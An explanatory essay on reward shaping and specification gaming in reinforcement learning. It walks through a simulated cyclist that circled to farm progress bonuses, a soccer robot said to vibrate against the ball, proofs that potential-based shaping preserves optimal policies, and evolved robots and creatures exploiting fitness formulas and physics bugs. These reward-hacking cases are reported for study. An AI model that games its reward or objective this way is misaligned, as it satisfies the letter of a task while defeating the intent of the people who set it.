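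Even when a reward arrives, it is hard to interpret. Randløv (1998) gave two reasons in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), an article in a Danish physics magazine. First, a reward is a single number, which doesn't show the agent what it should have done. If the agent turns the handlebars slightly to the right and receives a punishment, perhaps it should have kept them straight or turned them much further. Second, rewards come late. A bicycle may fall after a series of small turns, some of which caused the fall while others nearly prevented it. This is the same credit assignment problem that Lenat and Holland faced.

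Rare rewards can be enough if the agent gets enough practice. Randløv's example is Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which by 1995 played almost as well as the experts. It needed more than a million games against itself to reach that level. Backgammon also suits this kind of learning because every game ends with a winner, so even a player who moves at random gets some rewards, whereas a cyclist who wanders at random may never reach the goal.

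### Borrowing from animal trainers

Psychologists, most famously B. F. Skinner, used the word "shaping" for training an animal by rewarding behaviour that comes closer and closer to what the trainer wants. To teach a dog to touch a door handle with its nose, a trainer might first reward it for looking at the door, then only for walking towards it, and finally only for touching the handle. In the 1990s, researchers including Marco Dorigo, Marco Colombetti and Maja Matarić, who also published advice on reward design, applied the idea to learning robots.

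In reinforcement learning, "shaping" came to cover two techniques. One adds rewards for apparent progress without changing the task. The other starts with an easier version of the task, such as riding a bicycle that topples slowly, and gradually increases the difficulty while keeping the rewards the same. Randløv later put this second technique in the title of a paper, *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (2000).

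An agent can learn bad habits from practising with easier physics. Stabilisers let a child ride without learning to lean into a turn, so the child has to learn this once the stabilisers come off. But once the agent practises the full task, it is maximising the reward the designer originally chose. Extra rewards are riskier in this respect because they change what the agent is maximising, and the new total may favour different behaviour.

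An animal trainer can also stop rewarding a behavior. Once the dog reliably walks to the door, the trainer stops giving it treats for looking at the door. If the dog started pacing to and fro for treats, the trainer would notice and stop giving them. But a fixed bonus in a reward function is worth as much the thousandth time as the first, just as the thousandth bouillon cube counted as much as the first in Dantzig's diet.

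### Learning to stay upright

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) point out that a cyclist with a destination has to stay upright and get to the right place at the same time. They started with balance.

At each time step the agent received five numbers: the angle of the handlebars, the speed at which they were turning, and the bicycle's tilt, tilt speed and tilt acceleration. It then chose one of nine combinations of how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight to the side. The simulated bicycle had a vertical front fork, which simplified the equations but, according to Randløv, made the task harder for the agent.

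The agent was punished only for falling. *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Randløv's follow-up using the same bicycle, gives the rewards as 0 for each step the bicycle stayed up and −1 for a fall. With that paper's discount factor of 0.99, a fall ten steps away is worth −0.99⁹, or about −0.91, while a fall 500 steps away is worth about −0.007. The agent therefore gains by postponing the fall, and it can get the best possible total, 0, only by never falling.

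The learning method was Sarsa(λ). The name lists what the method uses at each step: state, action, reward, next state and next action. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward it will get if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. After each step it works out how wrong the latest estimate was:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward it has just received, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. It then corrects its estimates for recent states and actions as well as the latest one:

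Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ e(s, a)

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The last term, e(s, a), is an "eligibility trace", a fading record of how recently the agent took that action in that state. It is set to 1 when the agent takes the action, then multiplied by γλ at every step. In the follow-up, Randløv used α = 0.5 and λ = 0.95, so a trace lost about 6 per cent per step and halved roughly every 11 steps.

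Suppose every estimate is 0 when the bicycle first falls. The error δ is then −1. The estimate for the last action drops to −0.5, the one before it to −0.47, and the one ten steps before the last to −0.27. Without traces, the first fall would have changed only the last estimate, and the penalty would have spread to earlier actions one step at a time over later falls. Rewards spread backwards in the same way in Holland's bucket brigade.

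Learning was still slow. In one run that Randløv illustrates, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. Later the same agent could ride 30 to 40 metres before falling. Forty agents fell an average of about 500 times each before they could balance for 1,000 seconds, at which point Randløv and her colleagues ended the training. Randløv attributed the slow learning partly to the scarcity of feedback.

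This objective was hard to game, because an agent that never falls has done exactly what Randløv wanted. The reward did not depend on direction, so a cyclist that circled its starting point for 1,000 seconds would have legitimately earned a perfect score.

### Riding towards the goal

For the second problem, Randløv and Alstrøm put the goal 1,000 metres from the start. They used one neural network to keep the bicycle upright and another to steer. In the follow-up, 1,000 seconds of balancing corresponds to 2.8 kilometres, or about 10 kilometres an hour. At that speed, riding straight to the goal would take six minutes. An agent that had only learned to balance had no reason to ride towards the goal and would rarely, if ever, have come across it by chance.

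The reward for riding towards the goal was meant to steer the agent there, but the agent circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation that this "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". Some retellings describe the circles as tiny, but the largest were about as wide as a football pitch is long. At 10 kilometres an hour, a lap would have taken between 45 seconds and nearly two minutes.

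A small example shows how such a reward can go wrong. Four junctions, A, B, C and D, form a ring, and the goal is one step beyond C. The cyclist starts at A. The steps from A to B and from B to C lead towards the goal, while the steps from C to D and from D back to A lead away from it. Every step around the ring costs 1, to encourage the cyclist to hurry, and the step from C to the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards C. (The costs, bonus and prize are from Klassen's slides, which use a slightly different layout.)

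| Route | Total without the bonus | Total with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | −1 − 1 + 100 = 98 | 2 + 2 + 100 = 104 |
| One lap, no goal | −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4 | 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2 |
| One lap, then the goal | 94 | 106 |
| 100 laps, then the goal | −302 | 304 |

Without the bonus, the cyclist should go straight to the goal, because each lap loses 4 points. The bonus turns that loss into a gain of 2 points. After 53 laps the cyclist has 106 points, more than it would have got by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep going. A bigger prize for reaching the goal would not fix this. A prize of a million points would take about half a million laps to match, but circling forever would still earn more than any route that ends.

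This assumes that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, riding straight to the goal is worth about 102 and circling forever only about 52, so the bonus does no harm. With a discount factor of 0.996, the direct route is worth about 103 and circling about 126. A designer could therefore test a bonus, find that it works, and then make it fail by raising the discount factor slightly.

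In the bicycle experiment the goal was much further away than in this example, so discounting reduced the prize far more. If the discount factor was 0.99 and the agent made only one decision a second, which is surely too few to balance a bicycle, the six-minute ride would have reduced the prize to less than 3 per cent of its value. With ten decisions a second, almost nothing would have been left. So at the start of the ride, the reward for progress was probably the only thing that distinguished one direction from another.

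But this makes the circles harder to explain. Suppose the reward was proportional to the progress made towards the goal. On a lap with a radius of 50 metres, the cyclist rides 314 metres, and the outward half brings it 100 metres closer to the goal. If it rode the same distance straight towards the goal, it would get 314 metres closer and earn about three times as much. An agent that discounts later rewards should have favoured the straight line, at least until it reached the goal.

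Circling may therefore have produced a net gain in reward without being the best policy, even under the faulty reward function. Balance was probably a major reason the agent kept circling. A bicycle can be quite stable in a steady turn of the right radius, while riding in a fixed direction takes constant small corrections, and any mistake could end in a fall. Once the agent had found a safe way to keep collecting reward, it had little reason to try anything else. On this reading, the agent had not finished learning, and it kept circling partly because the reward function had no penalty for riding away from the goal. If the agent gave enough weight to rewards that came long after it could have reached the goal, the simpler explanation holds and circling was optimal.

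Either way, this was specification gaming of a badly written objective, like the school's prize for borrowing library books. In her magazine article, Randløv had described an agent that keeps a factory machine from overheating. She wrote that it doesn't care about the temperature and has only learned that high temperatures lead to punishment. In the same sense, the cyclist didn't care about reaching the goal.

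The same article presents reinforcement learning as convenient because the trainer need not know the right action in any situation, only which states are good and which to avoid. That was true of balancing, where a fall is plainly bad, but much less true of steering. Being 30 metres closer to the goal is good if the cyclist is heading there, but it means little if the cyclist is riding in circles.

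The obvious fix is to penalize riding away. If each step away from C in the ring subtracts an extra 3 points, the bonuses and penalties cancel over a lap, which again loses 4 points. Riding straight to the goal still scores 104, so the bonuses still encourage progress, but the cyclist can't accumulate them by circling. This is a simple case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell worked out the following year. Despite the setback, Randløv and Alstrøm did get their agent to balance and then ride to the goal.

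### The soccer player that vibrated

People who tell the cyclist's story usually tell a similar one about a soccer robot. David Andre and Astro Teller were training the robot and rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

The story comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which explains some well-known "bugs" in shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell seem to have heard it directly from Andre and Teller, whose published paper about their own soccer team does not include it.

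*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes a team of eleven simulated players for the 1998 RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition. Andre and Teller produced the team with genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by recombining and mutating their code. Most entrants wrote their players' skills by hand, but Andre and Teller wanted to evolve a team from the simulator's basic actions of turning, running and kicking. They still gave the first generation some crude routines for running to the ball and kicking it, which took about two hours to write and could evolve like the rest of the code.

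They had the same problem with rare rewards as Randløv and Alstrøm. In a longer version of the paper, Andre and Teller compare scoring even one goal to finding a needle in a haystack. So they gave each team credit for smaller achievements as well. Lower scores were better:

| What the score measured | Effect on a player's score |
|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | At most 0.001 |
| Kicking the ball when possible | At most 0.01 |
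| Keeping the ball out of the team's own half | At most 0.1 |
| Turning and running at least once | Penalty of 1 for failing to |
| Scoring goals | 1 point off per goal, up to 10 |
| Result of the game | 10 for a win, 30 for a draw, 40 for a loss |

The scale made vibrating a poor long-term strategy. A player who only kicked the ball could improve its score by 0.01 at most, while a single goal was worth a hundred times as much. Andre and Teller stress that once a team had learned to score, the smaller credits had no appreciable effect. A team also had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds before it could play against anyone. To advance further, it had to score against players who stood still and kicked the ball away, and then against the 1997 champions.

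Early on, when no team could score, the small credits would have mattered more, and a ball-hogging player might have done well. But according to the longer version of the paper, Andre and Teller gave the best kicking score only to a player that kicked the ball repeatedly and made it roll a minimum distance, just out of kicking range. A vibrating player's tiny touches would not have moved the ball that far. A player could still have tapped the ball, run after it and tapped it again in any direction, but that is at least close to dribbling.

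Andre and Teller may have added this rule after watching a player vibrate, but they give no reason for it, and they could have chosen the distance simply because they wanted proper kicks. The robot in the story may also have come from an earlier or separate project with a different learning method. The vibrating is quite plausible, since a fixed reward per touch would encourage it, but the evidence is second-hand. In the cyclist's case, the experimenters reported the failure themselves and gave the size of the circles.

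## When can extra rewards be added without changing what is best to do?

A year after Randløv and Alstrøm reported on the circling cyclist, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which bonuses a designer can safely add to any task. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher in states that look closer to success. (Φ is the Greek letter phi.) When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

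F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. The policies that were optimal without the extra reward are still optimal with it, and no other policy becomes optimal. That holds even if the designer chooses the potentials badly.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potentials to a landscape. The agent gains reward for climbing and loses reward for descending. A walk that ends where it began climbs exactly as far as it descends.

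In the ring of four junctions, a charge of 3 for each step back cancelled the bonus of 3 for each step towards C. Potentials of 0 for A, 3 for B, 6 for C and 3 for D produce exactly this bonus and this charge when there is no discounting (γ = 1):

| Step | Original reward | Change in potential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +3 | 2 |
| B to C | −1 | +3 | 2 |
| C to D | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| D to A | −1 | −3 | −4 |
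| Whole lap | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The γ in the formula matters when later rewards count for less. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the extra reward is just Φ(s′) − Φ(s). On a lap from A, the two bonuses are worth 5.7 after discounting and the two penalties that follow take away only 4.6, so the cyclist gains about 1.1 per lap from the shaping. With the correct formula, the four extra rewards are 2.7, 2.4, −3.3 and −3, and their discounted sum is exactly zero.

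### Two proofs

The shorter proof adds up the extra rewards along a journey. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Multiplying out the brackets gives

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. These pairs cancel, which is called telescoping, so only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left after T steps. In a task that goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is less than 1 and the potentials stay within some limit.

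The shaping therefore changes the agent's total by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on its starting state. If one policy beat another by 5 points before shaping, it still does. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that individual steps around a loop can have positive extra rewards. The proof only rules out raising the total by looping.

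The second proof, which Klassen sets out in his slides, looks at one decision at a time:

1. Let Q\*(s, a) be the highest total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]. Here R is the original reward, E averages over the states that might come next, and max picks the best next action a′.
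2. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. The left side becomes Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s).
3. On the right, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again, which changes nothing. The right side is now E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].
4. The two terms after R are exactly F. So the values Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfy the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with R + F as its reward. With γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so these are the shaped task's optimal values.

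Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, the state's potential. If going left is worth 10, going right is worth 8 and the potential is 6, the values become 4 and 2, and left is still better. Klassen adds that this also holds for the action values of any policy, so a slightly suboptimal policy is worse than the optimal one by the same amount before and after shaping.

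Part of this was already known in another field. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes last updated in 2025, Porteus published a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

### Other bonuses

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. *Inverse RL*, another set of lecture notes, states that if F is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and original rewards, no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original task.

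For example, two routes with the same number of steps might lead from one state to another, with a bonus that adds 3 more points along the first. In a task where the second route is really better by 1 point, the bonus makes the first look better by 2. A potential-based bonus cannot reverse the ranking like this, because its total depends only on the start, the end and the number of steps, and so it adds the same amount to both routes.

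The converse still allows other bonuses to be harmless in some tasks. For example, the original bonus in the ring was harmless with a discount factor of 0.99. A designer who knows enough about a task may be able to show that a particular bonus is safe there. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is always safe.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, found an intermediate case in the cart-pole task, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. They gave the agent a small bonus for pushing the cart towards the side the pole was leaning to. The agent could collect this bonus repeatedly, but doing so kept the pole up, as the task required. The bonus did much less damage than a similar one in a grid task, which kept the agent from the goal. It still changed what was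 best to do, because an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would have received no bonus.

The theorem also limits what can be inferred about a reward function from an expert's behaviour. R and R + F have the same optimal policies, so watching an optimal expert in one task cannot show which one the expert was maximising.

### Faster learning on a grid

Ng, Harada and Russell used a square grid to test whether safe bonuses were also useful. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one, receiving a reward of −1 for each step. It can try to go north, south, east or west. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise moves in a random direction.

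From most squares, the random moves are as likely to take the agent closer to the goal as farther away, so an agent heading for the goal gets 0.8 of a square closer per step on average. If the goal is d squares away, counted along the rows and columns, the trip should take about d/0.8 steps, so Ng, Harada and Russell used the potential Φ(s) = −d/0.8.

With this potential and no discounting, a step closer to the goal earns 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, and a step away earns −1.25 − 1 = −2.25. On a typical square, two of the four directions lead closer to the goal. An agent that tries to go in one of them gets closer 90 per cent of the time and earns 0 on average. An agent that tries to go away from the goal averages −2. Without shaping, every step earns −1, so the agent has no information about which way to go until it reaches the goal by chance.

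The shaped agents learned faster, even with a halved potential that greatly underestimated the length of the trip. The estimate evidently did not have to be very accurate.

In a second task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has already reached and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. If t is 40, the potential is −36 at the start and −28 after the first flag, so collecting the flag earns 8 points. The state includes which flags the agent has, so it cannot earn those points twice. This potential also sped up learning, as did a more carefully tuned one.

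A similar rule would have suited Baum's first Hayek machine, which gave rewards for partial progress in stacking blocks. Under that rule, removing a correct block would have subtracted as much reward as placing it had added.

The ideal potential is V\*(s), the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s. In the shaped task, every optimal action then has a value of zero and every other action has a value below zero, so the agent hardly needs to look ahead. Designers don't know V\* before solving the task, but they can try to approximate it, as they did with the distance estimate.

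### Potentials as starting guesses

Wiewiora showed that an agent with a table of Q-values can get the same effect without extra rewards by adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-value of every action in each state s.

Suppose two versions of the cyclist ride from A to B with γ = 1. The first receives shaping rewards, and all its estimates start at 0. Its reward is −1 + 3 = 2, so the error in its estimate is 2 + 0 − 0 = 2. The second receives no shaping rewards, but its estimates start at 0 for A and 3 for B. Its reward is −1, so its error is −1 + 3 − 0 = 2. Wiewiora proved by induction that the two agents keep making identical corrections as long as they have the same experiences.

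They also choose actions with the same probabilities if they choose by comparing the estimates within a state, because adding Φ(s) to all of those estimates leaves the differences between them unchanged. This is true of an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate, and also of agents that add exploration in the usual ways.

On this view, a potential is a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects. A bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where an agent has to find a goal. If the agent's initial estimates are too low, the time it needs may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and its moves are reliable, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent keeps trying actions whose estimates have not yet fallen.

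### Tasks that end

The telescoping sum leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which vanishes if the task never ends. In practice, most training uses episodes that end, and they can end in different states.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the agent is in a state with a potential of 0, one step away from two possible endings. The first ending gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so when γ is more than about 0.1, the agent's best choice becomes the first ending, even though the second gives more of the original reward.

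Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step. This wasn't enough, because the states just before the endings could have the same misleading potentials. He later solved this by treating the potential as zero wherever an episode stops, including when it runs out of time. A state where one episode stops can still have its ordinary potential in an episode that passes through it.

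Under this rule, the cyclist in the ring loses its 6 points of potential when it moves from C to the goal. That step now earns 94 instead of 100, so the direct route earns 2 + 2 + 94 = 98, the same as without shaping.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potentials as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, note that the existing proofs assumed fixed potentials, and they extended the guarantee to ones that change. The extra reward becomes

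γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where the subscripts give the time at which the agent is in each state. If B has a potential of 3 when the cyclist arrives, the charge for leaving B must also be based on 3, even if somebody has meanwhile raised the potential to 5. The terms then cancel as before.

This rule is easy to break by accident. Many deep reinforcement learning programs store past steps and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee no longer applies if a program updates the potential of the state the agent reached but keeps the old potential of the state the agent left.

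A more ambitious idea was to let people give any bonus they liked and have the program turn it into potentials. People often find it easier to say "go right or down" than to put a number on every state. Harutyunyan and colleagues had the agent learn a second set of values, Φ(s, a), using the negative of the person's bonus as the reward. Once learned, and leaving chance aside, these satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −bonus + γΦ(s′, a′)

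which rearranges to γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = bonus. The difference in potentials therefore reproduces the bonus the person asked for.

The test used a 20-by-20 grid with the goal at the bottom right, and a bonus for every attempt to move right or down. An agent that received the bonus directly learned to keep collecting it and got worse at reaching the goal over time. An agent that used the learned potentials reached the goal sooner than one with no bonus. The method seemed to combine the convenience of an arbitrary bonus with the 1999 guarantee.

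But the guarantee did not hold. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found an error in the proof. These potentials depend on the action as well as the state, so shaping can lower the values of two actions in the same state by different amounts. To compare the actions fairly, the agent has to add the potentials back. The original proof used their initial values, which were all zero, so no correction seemed necessary. But the initial values are right only for the agent's first action. After that, the agent has to add back the current values.

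Behboudian and colleagues showed the error on a grid of four squares, where the agent received a bonus for moving away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even when they made it explore more. The earlier experiments had used only helpful bonuses, so they could not have revealed the problem.

Adding the right correction restored the guarantee, but the agent then learned more slowly with good advice than with none. Behboudian and colleagues proposed leaving the rewards unchanged and letting the advice bias the agent's choice of action, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. This worked with both good and bad advice. In the four-square task, however, they chose the number of episodes separately for each case, and the best values were 50 for good advice and 5 for bad. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess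 the number of episodes.

Other researchers have looked for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, that don't change what is best to do. Bahrpeyma reviews several methods by Forbes and colleagues. One, from 2024, subtracts all the bonuses by the end of the episode. Another, from 2025, uses the agent's value estimates to adjust a bonus whenever the bonus would make a worse action look better. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, the 2025 method kept the benefit of the curiosity bonus, while the earlier corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus. These methods do not contradict the converse, because they use more information about the task or the agent than a fixed bonus does.

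### The same optimum but different learning

The theorem is about which policies are optimal, not how long an agent takes to find one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow.

Even with the ideal potential, V\*, shaping can fail if the agent's initial Q-values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid. With initial Q-values of 0, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took much longer to become steady. With initial values of 1 or −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. At 1, every action turned out worse than expected, so the agent had to try them all, possibly many times. At −1, almost any action turned out better than expected, so the agent tended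 to repeat the first one it tried.

Müller and Kudenko show that a designer can compensate by adding a constant to the potentials of all states except final ones. This doesn't change what is best to do, but it also changes the reward for the last step of an episode. With γ = 0.99, raising the reward for every ordinary step by 0.01 requires lowering those potentials by 1, which raises the reward for the last step by 1 wherever the episode ends. An agent might then learn to end its episodes quickly in the wrong place.

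Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured such effects with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning method. In one of their tasks, the agent crosses a 9-by-9 grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. It sees only the squares near it, gets a reward only at the goal, and dies if it enters the lava. They compared an agent without shaping to agents with three kinds of extra reward. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal and another the length of the shortest safe path. The third kind was a bonus for getting closer in a straight line, with no charge for moving away, much like the cyclist's. Each version had ten training runs:

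| Extra reward | Average success rate over training | Early episodes ending in lava | Runs that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 22.5% | 1 |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 53.3% | 3 |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 28.9% | 0 |
| Bonus without a charge | 0% | 7.7% | 10 |

(These figures are for an agent that sees a 7-by-7 area, and "early" means the first 500,000 of 3 million steps.)

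The bonus without a penalty also failed in all ten runs of an easier task that had a wall in place of the lava. The trained agents went in loops in nearly every episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that stepping back and forth between two squares forever earns about 2 points after discounting, comparable to what the agent could earn by going to the goal. The same mistake in the reward had produced the same behaviour in the bicycle experiment 28 years earlier, although the learner here was much more modern.

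The 1999 guarantee applies to both potentials, but only the shortest-path one clearly helped. Agents without shaping mostly failed because they could not find the gap, and the straight-line distance does not account for the gap. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant in these runs, but it was clearer when the agent saw a 5-by-5 area.

Grześ's rule partly caused the deaths in the lava. The potentials rose from −1 at the start towards 0 at the goal, and because lava also ends the episode, the rule required its potential to be 0 too. Halfway to the goal, an agent with the straight-line potential gets an extra 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most about 0.12 for a step in the right direction. The discounted shaping total is the same whether the episode ends in lava or at the goal, so dying is never optimal. But an agent that has just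 started to learn has little experience of the goal, so the larger immediate reward for dying made early training more dangerous.

One failure remains unexplained. In the task with the wall, 3 of the 10 agents with a 5-by-5 view and the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all 10 without shaping learned. With negative potentials, an agent gets a tiny reward for standing still, because γΦ(s) − Φ(s) is positive. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected this reward was the cause and shifted the potentials to make it a penalty, but 2 of 10 agents still failed. The tasks were small and used a single PPO configuration, so the failure rates may not carry over to other settings.

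### Shaping with language models

Designers have begun to use AI models to write bonuses or estimate potentials. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines reward functions written by language models, which were not potential-based and so were not guaranteed to leave the best behavior unchanged. According to the paper, a bonus repeated at every step can make it worthwhile to delay finishing a task. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids that problem, but it can still change which route is best.

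*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses the potential-based form, which leaves the best behavior unchanged. A model that handles both images and text helps produce the potentials, and the method relies on Devlin and Kudenko's extension to improve them throughout training. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* also uses this form, but its pilot experiment omitted the shaping to save computing time, so the experiment provides no evidence that the language model's potentials speed up learning.

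Other papers deliberately give up the guarantee. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses frequent progress rewards that may not satisfy the theorem, because good potentials are hard to find for tasks such as navigating websites. *PGPO* (2026) uses differences in potential to decide which steps of a long task deserve credit. It converts these differences into a training signal rather than simply adding them to the reward, so the 1999 proof does not automatically cover it.

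### The original reward

Potential-based shaping guarantees only that what was optimal under the original reward function stays optimal. If that function has a loophole, shaping preserves it, and a good potential may help the agent find it sooner. The cyclist's original task, reaching the goal, was sound, and the bonus caused the problem. But if a soccer robot is rewarded only for touching the ball, vibrating next to the ball may well be optimal, and if so, it will remain optimal after any potential-based shaping.

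*medR* (2026) designs rewards for learning medical treatment policies from patient records. Its original reward is based on whether patients die, and the paper argues that preserving the optimal policy for that reward is desirable only if mortality alone defines ideal care. It therefore keeps potentials as a way to track changes in a patient's health, but does not require them to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

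## What loopholes did early evolutionary computation find?

Behaviour that exploits a loophole in a fitness function can spread through a whole population in a few generations. Some researchers closed the obvious loopholes in advance. *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent* (Floreano and Mondada, 1994) gives a good example, with the fitness formula and the behaviour observed.

The population consisted of 80 small neural networks, which took turns driving a real robot around a looping corridor. The robot, Khepera, had two wheels, was 55 millimetres across, and detected walls with eight infrared sensors. Each network drove for 80 moves of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds. The wheels then turned at random speeds for five seconds, so that the place where one network stopped would not affect the next one's score.

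The fitness function was

Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

where all three quantities run from 0 to 1. V is the average speed of the two wheels, ignoring direction. Δv is the difference between their speeds when direction counts, so it is 0 if both wheels turn the same way at the same speed and 1 if they turn at full speed in opposite directions. The last quantity, i, is the reading of the most active sensor, which is high when a wall is very close.

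The table gives the score for three tricks and for ordinary driving, with idealised values. It also gives the score each would get if the formula had only two of its three factors.

| Behaviour | V | Δv | i | Without speed | Without straightness | Without wall distance | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still in the open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spinning on the spot in the open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
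| Pressing against a wall, wheels turning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Driving freely | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Each of the shorter formulas makes a different trick the best behaviour in the table. With all three factors, every trick scores zero.

Multiplying the three factors matters as much as choosing them. If the score were their average, a robot standing still would score 0.67, because two of its factors are perfect. A robot that drove carefully at a fifth of full speed would score only 0.63, so a population of slow drivers might well have evolved to stand still. With multiplication, the slow driver scores 0.14 and the stationary robot scores 0.

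In the first generations, most of the networks made the robot rotate in place. This scored almost nothing, so it was probably what random networks tend to do. The best early networks moved forward in a straight line at about 2 millimetres per second, covering less than the robot's width in a 24-second trial. By about the 50th generation, the best ones drove smooth laps without touching the walls. They never went faster than 48 millimetres per second, although the motors allowed 80. Floreano and Mondada attribute this to the 300-millisecond gap between sensor readings. At full speed the robot would have travelled 24 millimetres between readings, and the narrowest passages had only 25 millimetres of clearance.

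Floreano and Mondada wanted something like exploration, but their formula, Φ, does not measure where the robot goes. A robot that shuttled back and forth along one straight stretch could have scored about as well as one that drove laps. The evolved robots did not do this, perhaps partly because the shape of the corridor gave them no reason to reverse. Robots that drove backwards, with only two sensors facing the direction of travel, also tended to get stuck.

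### Creatures in faulty physics

Karl Sims's virtual creatures, also from 1994, had bodies made of blocks and evolved to swim, walk or jump in a physics simulator. Sims warned at the time that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors. He considered this an amusing but not very practical way to debug a simulator. He also wrote that creatures could reach high "walking" speeds by falling over, so he let each one collapse and settle before he measured its speed. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) mentions outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating". According to Lehman and colleagues' 2018 collection, some swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the simulator's arithmetic pushed them forward, and some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into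 the air.

Falling over was again a loophole when Peter Krcah of Charles University in Prague evolved creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored them by how high the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as much as before. Krcah watched them and saw that they had a heavy "head" on top of a long pole. They kicked their foot off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot up into the air.

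The second formula failed because it tracked the height of one particular block, the one that started lowest. If a creature shaped like a pole 100 centimetres tall turns upside down and rests its head on the ground, that block is now 100 centimetres up, so the creature scores 100. Sims had used the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment, which gives the same somersault a score of zero.

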